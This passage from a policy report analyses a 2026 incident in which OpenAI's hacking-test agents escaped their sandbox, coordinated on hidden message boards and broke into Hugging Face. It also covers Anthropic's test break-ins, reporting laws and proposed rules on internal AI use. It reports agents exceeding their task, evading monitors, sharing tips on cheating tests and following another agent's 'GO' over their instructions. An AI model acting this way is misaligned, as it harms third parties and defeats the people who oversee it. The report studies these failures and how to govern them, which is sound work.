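| Late May | One team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders in charge of incident response remain unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
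| 4–7 July | Agents' activity crashes Artifactory, and on 5 July responders find that an intruder has administrator control of it | Staff take it offline, block the weaknesses they know about, rebuild it and resume the tests on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is safe |
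| 19–21 July | A security alert flags unusual activity involving Artifactory on 19 July | Staff stop the tests, trace the break-in to OpenAI's agents on 20 July and announce it on 21 July |

The repairs on 5 and 6 July closed the routes responders knew about, but agents found another just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI noticed nothing for the next eleven days.

People at OpenAI knew enough to stop the tests much earlier. By 27 June, responders had found the message board and traced it to ExploitGym, but the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later did not know the board existed. Knowing about it would have given them a good reason to keep the tests off until the agents could no longer communicate. In a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In its technical report,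 it said only that they could have.

OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so the staff may have thought that tracing the alert to ExploitGym explained it. But the agents were attacking the company's own software server, which was not one of their assigned targets.

OpenAI's staff investigated their alerts and correctly identified much of what was happening, whereas Knight Capital's staff had generally not read the emails that could have warned them about their router. But OpenAI's staff seem to have lacked a clear rule about when to stop a test and whom to tell, which is one of the things OpenAI has since promised to fix.

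### How large the attack was

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and joined anyway. OpenAI describes one that stopped because nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board, and the first took this as authorisation and resumed. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

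The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained some internal data, four private collections of code and passwords for the company's live systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before OpenAI got in touch about its agents.

The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a group of the company's own research computers and read 956 stored passwords and keys. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done to Hugging Face partly because of this alert. It might well have found out anyway, because the name of its Artifactory server had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.

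OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data and gives no estimate of what the break-in cost Hugging Face. OpenAI itself had to rebuild several systems and pause some of its training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Without a figure, it is hard to say whether the loss was outsized, as Knight's was. The incident is much better evidence about scrutiny than about the size of losses.

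### The safeguards OpenAI left off

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that it had deliberately run the test without the filters that stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. This aim is sensible because a model that refused every hacking request would score zero on ExploitGym even if it could break into a bank's systems, and OpenAI would then underestimate what someone could do with a stolen copy.

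But the filters were only one of the protections missing from the test:

| Protection | What it does | What OpenAI found afterwards | Would it have spoiled the measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (classifiers) | Block dangerous hacking work | They would have flagged the agents' answers as unsafe | Yes |
| Production set-up | Gives the model instructions, including to stay within bounds, and controls how it uses tools | It can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold | Possibly |
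| Automatic review | Has a second model check actions that need extra permissions | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records tested | Probably not, if it blocked only actions outside the task |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff | The current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | No |

The filters had to be off because they would have blocked the test. It is less clear whether OpenAI also had to leave out the production set-up. Instructions to be careful might discourage a model from trying legitimate solutions, but OpenAI could have run the test with and without them and compared the scores.

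OpenAI could have used chain-of-thought monitoring in these tests and still measured the models' full ability, because such monitoring can alert staff without limiting what an agent does. It already monitored many of its main training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents this way, but it had not extended the monitoring to these tests, in which it had told agents to hack.

This gap is the strongest evidence that OpenAI under-governed the test. The contrast with products is especially clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers were using the same model with the full set of protections. The internal research model had no customers, and OpenAI ran it with fewer protections even though it was the one trained to be unusually persistent.

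### What tests after the fact can show

OpenAI's findings about its safeguards come from experiments it ran after the incident. They are useful, but in each experiment OpenAI tested something narrower than whether the safeguard would have prevented the break-in.

OpenAI created a new evaluation to test the production set-up, measuring how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. It compared the usual research instructions, which are short and generic, with those it uses in its products. OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary and says the tendency to attack "can drop" more than a hundredfold with the production set-up, which may mean that it dropped less in some experiments. OpenAI attributes the result to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage of the technical report and to that of Codex, its coding program, in another. It does not say which model it tested. It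 had locked away the main model by late July, so the result may come from a different one.

With so many agents, even a hundredfold drop in each one's chance of attacking infrastructure might not have prevented an attack. If 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of attacking, we would expect 200 of them to do it. If the chance were a hundred times smaller, we would expect only two, but the chance of at least one attacking would still be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or 86%.

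On the other hand, two agents would have had very little help. METR thinks the agents together achieved several things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. The production set-up might therefore have prevented the Hugging Face break-in without preventing every attempt to escape the sandbox. The experiment could test this only if it gave the agents a message board full of encouragement from others, and OpenAI does not say whether it did.

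The claim about monitoring has a different weakness, which is that it concerns the system OpenAI was using in late August, after the company had improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A detector will usually do well on a case its designers have already studied. A more informative evaluation would run the monitors that existed in early July on the July records, and the new ones on tests that nobody had used to improve them. OpenAI would also need to report how many false alarms the monitors raised, because staff who receive hundreds a day will start to ignore them.

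Still, this claim is fairly easy to believe, because the agents were so open about what they were doing. In one passage that OpenAI quotes, an agent notes that it is attacking another company and calls this "arguably unauthorized". The agents had also been on the internet for about three days before they first got into Hugging Face's systems, which was long enough for even a mediocre monitor to notice something.

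It is less certain that anyone would have acted on the alert. When a different monitoring tool alerted staff on 27 June, they found the message board and let the test continue. They might have done the same after an alert on 9 July, although that alert would have included agents' own statements about what they intended, which are harder to explain away than unusual network traffic.

OpenAI had mixed incentives in reporting these results. The results reassure customers that its products are safer than its research systems, but they also make OpenAI look worse for having left the protections off. Monitoring combined with a firm rule for stopping tests would probably have prevented the break-in. The evidence that the production set-up would have done so is weaker.

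### Whether a test counts as internal deployment

If internal deployment means using a model for real work, the ExploitGym runs were not internal deployment, because OpenAI used the agents' answers only for measurement. The agents still had enough access to attack two companies.

The status of the main model is also unclear. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then said a week later that it was an internal research prototype never intended for release. OpenAI says a small number of employees used it for internal research. One of METR's agreed questions was whether the models were internally deployed or used only for testing, but OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR did not investigate whether the model contributed to later products, for example by generating training data for them.

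For questions about scrutiny, it makes more sense to count such tests as internal use. The danger depends on what a model can do and reach, not on whether anyone needs its answers. Tests may be riskier than ordinary use, because companies run them before they know what a model can do, and often with safeguards off. If a company's checks begin only when staff start using a model for their work, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview did, they will come too late to prevent an accident during testing.

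The sandbox and Artifactory were both internal-use tools. OpenAI ran Artifactory to support its own research and gave many agents the same login. Much of the incident depended on this service, which nobody had designed to keep determined agents apart.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from the research system where the agents had run, and shut down the internal model. It then announced broader changes:

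- High-risk agents have to run in more isolated sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring is compulsory for training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of its successor, Astra, this extends to all use with tools.
- Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
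- New rules will specify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.
- Training will reward models for recognising that a task is broken and stopping, or asking for help.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change, because it would stop a test unless staff could show that nothing was wrong. In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Half an hour also seems fast enough for an attack like this one, in which the agents took most of a day to spread from one Hugging Face server to several groups of servers. But at Knight Capital, waiting 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million. A faster attack would need an automatic stop, which OpenAI says it is working towards.

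But *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), a *Fortune* article, reported that OpenAI's evaluations of Astra had found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning could reveal about misbehaviour. Monitoring that would have worked in July may therefore work less well on newer models. This makes the stronger sandboxes more important, since they don't depend on anyone understanding an agent's intentions.

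### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited the three outside researchers and agreed on the terms with them. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI's staff answered questions openly. OpenAI gave the researchers about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than a million entries from the message board.

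On their first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" when it received a fuller set on later visits. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, its conclusions might have been quite different.

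There were several other limits:

- OpenAI restricted the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warning in May and the attack on OpenAI's own computers on 19 July.
- The researchers could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions did not remove anything important to its conclusions.
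- The transcripts were far too long to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It made mistakes, and it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that it had misled them.

The AI analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) described this dependence as a possible weakness of the investigation.

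The most serious limit is that METR's agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI had handled the incident and whether its remedies were adequate. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not test this. It has not confirmed the hundredfold drop or the claim about earlier alerts, and it did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but does not say that CrowdStrike repeated the safeguard experiments.

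Critics thought a company should not have this much control over an investigation of itself. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms made a genuinely independent inquiry impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that METR depends on companies for access. METR says it also did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

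The investigation was valuable because it established how many agents took part and how they reasoned, and corrected the impression that they were mainly seeking the test's solutions. But it focused on the agents, and no comparable outside investigation has examined the decisions of OpenAI's staff.

### Anthropic's three break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic published the first results of its own search in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed.

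Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, they were actually online, so they did not need to escape. When they came across real systems, the models mostly assumed these were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. In another case, harmful software that Claude had published online ran on 15 real computers.

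The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real but kept going. Mythos 5 suspected it, then persuaded itself otherwise. An unreleased research model stopped once it was convinced. Anthropic finds the newest model's behaviour somewhat encouraging but warns against drawing conclusions from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

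As at OpenAI, the safeguards that protect customers were off so that the tests would measure the models' full ability. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which seems mostly right, though less so for Opus 4.7. The missing check was even simpler than the one at OpenAI, since someone could have just tried to open a website from the test machine before the test began.

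The dates are good evidence that the faults lasted because nobody was looking. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything. When Anthropic began its search on 23 July, it found signs of the problem that day and had identified all three incidents by the next.

### OpenAI's later disclosures

OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, only a few cases in which its models had used login details already exposed online. Two more incidents became public in September.

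The first involved DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming that anyone can edit. Nolan reports that OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months, sharing tips on cheating in tests and avoiding human monitors. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents. In June, the site's moderators began deleting the pages, and one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found out and shut the agents down.

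OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not fully address the claim about executives. It also argued that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish its own reporting framework.

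In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to the headline of Hollingworth's report for Cyber Daily (2026).

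The Medicare breach happened first, but the public heard about it two months after the one at Hugging Face. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The government may have caused some of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used officials' emails and texts to describe delays in Canberra.

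## Which laws reach AI used inside its developer, and what has been proposed

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in a day after tracing it to its own agents, but probably no law required it to tell a government. Most product rules take effect when a company offers something to customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes that testing before release is standard where the main risk is to the consumer, as with cars and toys. Such testing works less well for a model that can do harm before anyone buys it.

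California and New York have passed laws that explicitly cover internal use. Whether the European Union's AI Act covers it is disputed. Congress has considered several bills but has not passed such a law.

### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law as California enacted it. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, so the law applies even if it never releases the model.

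A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews these risks when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

The law does not require any particular control. Breaking OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing tests would break the law only if OpenAI had written the rule into its framework.

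A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A loss the size of Knight Capital's would be less than half the $1 billion threshold.

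Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. They can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

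- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

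The deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees. The rules do not cover disclosures to journalists, so they would not have protected the OpenAI employees who told Reuters about the German wiki.

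Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions and its duties on internal use. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

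New York sets stricter deadlines. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so, so it can't postpone the deadline by putting off a formal finding. A large developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

Large developers also have to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew the registration every two years and share the office's costs. The office can make rules and may consider requiring further reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

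Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower section. It also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model developed and used only in California would not be covered.

### The EU AI Act and "putting into service"

The EU AI Act treats an AI system differently from the general-purpose model inside it. An agent that can open files and run commands is a system, and the trained model it runs on is one part of that system. The act covers providers that place a system on the market or put it into service, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". On a plain reading, a company that gives an agent it has built to its engineers in Europe is putting a system into service.

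However, the rules that matter most for frontier companies concern models, and those rules mention only placing a model on the market. Kwon and Casper use Recital 97, part of the act's introductory text, to argue that the rules can still cover internal use. Under that recital, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts the system into service. Since a model needs tools and connections to do real work inside a company, they think most internal use would qualify. But recitals guide interpretation and do not impose duties, so this reading could be disputed.

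Companies could also rely on two exceptions:

- **Article 2(8)** excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. A company could argue that a model it never releases is always at this stage. Kwon and Casper reply that the stage ends once staff start using the model operationally.
- **Article 2(6)** excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company could call its AI research scientific. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to build a commercial successor is product development and should not qualify.

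*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* calls it "an open question" whether the act covers AI used inside its developer, and describes the scientific research exception as especially complex. It also considers whether the act could apply because the company using the system is in the EU, or because people in the EU use what the system produces. This could matter a great deal for American companies. If a model in San Francisco writes code for a chatbot sold in Paris, it is debatable whether anyone in Europe is using the model's output.

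The case for coverage seems strong when staff in Europe use an agent for everyday work. It is much weaker for a model that only researchers in California use and that the company never sells.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets out more detailed duties. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they don't have to give regulators a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results until they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mainly get the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its processes.

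| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Covers internal use | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Regular information on internal risks | Summary every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Summary every three months, unless the state agrees otherwise | Safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the harm; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
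| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | Nothing in the act | General EU whistleblower rules |

### Federal bills and pre-emption

A federal law could pre-empt, or replace, the two state laws. In June 2026, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a House bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would also pre-empt state laws. It would legally require AI companies to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

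A power to block releases would not affect a model that its developer does not plan to release. If Congress overrode the state laws without adding its own duties on internal use, no American law would clearly cover such use.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But it would ban deploying a noncompliant model only when the model leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years without the department finding out.

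Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees for the most advanced models but is open to a single national rule on issues like deepfakes and content labels.

### Three gaps in the laws

Kwon and Casper identify three ways these laws can fail to regulate internal AI: it may be unclear whether a law applies, checks may happen at fixed times while the system keeps changing, and regulators may not know enough to intervene.

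Their main example of unclear scope in the state laws is the word "extensively", which neither law defines. Twenty engineers trying out a model for a week might or might not be using it extensively. The effect is limited because the word applies to only one duty, the review before heavy internal use. The duty to manage internal risks and the requirement for regular summaries have no such limit. A bigger problem is that neither law defines "internal use". A company could argue that a model it is only testing is not in use, although OpenAI's incident happened during a test. It is unclear whether European law covers internal use at all.

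Checking at fixed times is a weakness of the state laws. OpenAI saw the first warning sign about seven weeks before the break-in, so everything from that sign to the attack could have happened between two summaries. A summary may also be out of date if staff have since retrained the model or given it new tools.

The EU's Code handles this better on paper, because it requires new assessments when a model gets more computing power or access to more tools. But the company decides whether a change is important enough to update its report. Suppose it makes ten changes that each improve the model's performance by 3%. It might reasonably call each one minor, but together they improve performance by 34% (1.03^10 = 1.34). Comparing each new version with the one in the last full assessment, rather than with the previous version, would solve much of this problem.

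The lack of information seems the most serious of the three gaps. Nuclear regulators in the United States have inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins. California and New York will get summaries that companies write about themselves, without the underlying test results or a procedure for verifying the summaries. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the states need a way to detect them.

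New York's register would be of limited help, because regulators could probably already name most of the few companies that train models this large and earn over $500 million a year. They are much less likely to know which unreleased models those companies have and what the models are permitted to do. New York's office could use its rule-making power to ask for this information, and California's whistleblowers might reveal it. But a whistleblower has to recognise that something is wrong, and the OpenAI staff who first found the agents' message board thought the test could continue.

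### What the laws required after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July. Only one of the two state laws, SB 53, was in force at the time. OpenAI had to report the break-in to California only if it was one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

Two of the four require death or injury, and nobody has reported any. A third requires a catastrophic risk to materialise. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, but the damage was almost certainly far below $1 billion.

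The remaining possible ground for a report is deception. The agents got around network controls, used a hidden message board and tried to get their answers past the scorer. OpenAI could argue that breaking through a control is not the same as deceiving the company, and that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It would have more trouble relying on the exception for tests, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The law could reasonably be read either way, which is a weakness in a reporting rule because companies will tend to choose the reading that does not require a report.

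If the break-in did count, these would have been the deadlines:

| | Who would report to whom | Deadline, counting from 20 July | Other doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | OpenAI to California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | When OpenAI "discovered" the incident |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | OpenAI to New York's Department of Financial Services | 23 July | Whether the main model operated in New York |
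| EU AI Act and Code | OpenAI to the EU's AI Office | 25 July | Whether the act covers tests of an unreleased model |

The reporting deadlines depend on which day counts as the discovery. On 5 July, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of Artifactory, OpenAI's internal software server. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident that day, California's deadline was 20 July. New York's would have been 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Having to write a report that early might have led someone to ask whether the tests should resume, though the report alone would not have stopped the attack.

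Under the New York and European laws, the case for a report would have rested largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling but used for only about 5% of the agents. The unreleased model that ran the other 95% is harder to bring under either law. SB 53 also covers the internal model less fully. It required OpenAI to publish a transparency report when it released Sol, but not to publish one on the internal model.

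OpenAI might also have had to mention the incident in its next quarterly summary to California, if it treated the test as internal use and assessed the catastrophic risk. The state keeps both summaries and incident reports confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI sent either. From 2027, California will publish anonymised annual figures on the incidents it has reviewed.

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, developers would have to report only certain events, such as at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, or a loss of control. These events would count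 only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

ExploitGym was structured testing, so the bill might exempt the incident its sponsors used to justify it. The draft bill was dated 13 July, before the break-in became public, which probably explains the oversight. One could argue that the attack stopped being part of the test when it reached another company's servers, but it would be safer to state this in the bill. If the bill exempted only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, companies still wouldn't have to report every successful hack in a hacking test.

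### Internal rules and disclosure

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, the 2025 study by Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal use. Companies would test internal models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend, and set rules on who may use each model and for what. A technical team would run these controls and a separate board would oversee them. The companies would also share selected information with governments and draw up emergency plans with them.

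Much of this proposal resembles what US regulators asked of banks in 2011, including an inventory of models, limits on their use and independent reviewers. It could have helped in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff had no clear rule about when to stop a test. But the company would appoint its own board, which might have as little influence as JPMorgan's model reviewers did.

Charnock and colleagues focus on what companies should disclose. They define internal deployment broadly, so a company would report its own use of a model whether or not customers can also use it. This avoids the main fault of transparency reports, which companies must publish only when they release something. In OpenAI's case, the most useful disclosures would have been which agents could reach the internet through Artifactory and which tests had no chain-of-thought monitoring. Either fact might have led an outsider to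 ask the right question before July.

Companies also have the best reasons to keep those facts secret. A list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker, and perhaps a misaligned model that read it. Details of how a company uses AI in research could help its competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

SB 53 deals with this by making the summaries confidential and allowing companies to redact what they publish, but this means independent researchers can't check the claims. Cotra thinks the confidentiality isn't worth that loss at present, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors therefore have no accepted standard to compare a company with, and researchers need to see the evidence to develop one.

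A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish test results and the share of internal use that they monitor, but tell only regulators and outside evaluators where the gaps are. This works only if regulators have staff who can understand what they receive.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and slower AI development overall. The speed limit is meant to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which models build successively better models with little human involvement.

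The limit would require a company to wait after training a new model before using it to help develop a more capable one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and possibly much longer later. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, says the company is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

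Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work 20% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back about 2.3 days, because the work they do in that time with the old model would have taken 11.7 days with the new one. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait sets them back 7 days.

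| Speed-up from the new model | Work lost in a 14-day wait | Work lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 4.7 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 45 days |

The rule therefore imposes little burden when AI adds little to research and a larger one when each model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is sensible for a speed limit.

The wait also provides time for checks, and 14 days is much longer than the 24 hours for which Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools. Somebody has to use that time to look for faults, so the proposal depends on Amodei's other principles, especially testing and outside evaluators. Evaluators inside the company could also check whether it was keeping to the rule, because nobody outside could easily tell which model had written a piece of training code.

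Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, and only research meant to make future models more capable. So staff could presumably use a new model on day one to maintain servers or do safety research, and an agent doing that work could still delete other people's computing jobs.

Critics mostly object that the 14-day wait is too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a scenario in which rapid self-improvement takes six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. The six waits would total 12 weeks, and the delay would be even shorter if research continued with older models.

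In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland argues that an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe, and neither can currently demonstrate the answer.

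### Release before research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would also bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*). Companies could still take time to add safeguards before release, and they would not have to release every model. For example, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 for AI research only after Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, had been available to the public for 90 days.

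Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow if nothing changes. Preparing a release takes work on filters, interfaces and legal questions, which distracts from building the next model. A company may also come to think that reaching superintelligence first is worth more than selling its current models. Requiring companies to release their models would bring back the outside observers that internal models lack.

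A week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* proposed a simpler rule under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development. Using METR's data, Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by about five points on average on the company's capabilities index between late February and late September 2026. If 1.5 points is about a month of progress, as Mowshowitz estimated, the lead was a little over three months. Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to release its models that much sooner or do its research with older ones.

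Brinton thinks companies could follow the rule without losing much revenue and that the United States would keep its lead over China, but accepts that the rule would not slow development enough by itself. The rule also sets no minimum period of public use, so a company could release a model and use it to develop its successor the same day, before outsiders had learned anything about it. Patel's 90-day minimum would prevent this.

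The most important objection to both rules is that releasing a model spreads its dangerous abilities. Among millions of users, some will try to get around the filters, and a single user who gets help with a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe. Patel replies that if a company's safeguards are too weak for public release, it should not trust the same model to build its successor, because the model could sabotage the training data or the successor's sandbox. In Patel's view, the problems a company has to solve for public release are a subset of those it has to solve for AI research.

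This is only partly right. A public model has to resist strangers who want help with weapons, while an internal research model mainly serves vetted employees. A model's obedience could make it safe with those employees but dangerous in public. Patel's reply is much stronger if the company can't control the model or understand its reasoning, because vetting users doesn't solve that problem. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have described their companies' strongest models this way.

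Release could also help competitors, who might use the model in their own research. Patel suggests that public versions could refuse to do advanced AI research. That would protect the company's lead, but it would keep outsiders from testing the model on the work the rule is meant to make safer. Giving selected outside researchers the unrestricted version would help, though far fewer people could test it than if it were public.

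None of these three rules would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. The waiting period applies to research. A rule that requires release first must still let companies test their models before releasing them, and OpenAI was running such a test. To prevent a similar accident, a law would have to cover the tests, for example by requiring monitoring and a secure sandbox whenever a company switches off a model's usual safeguards.

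## What the cases share and where AI differs

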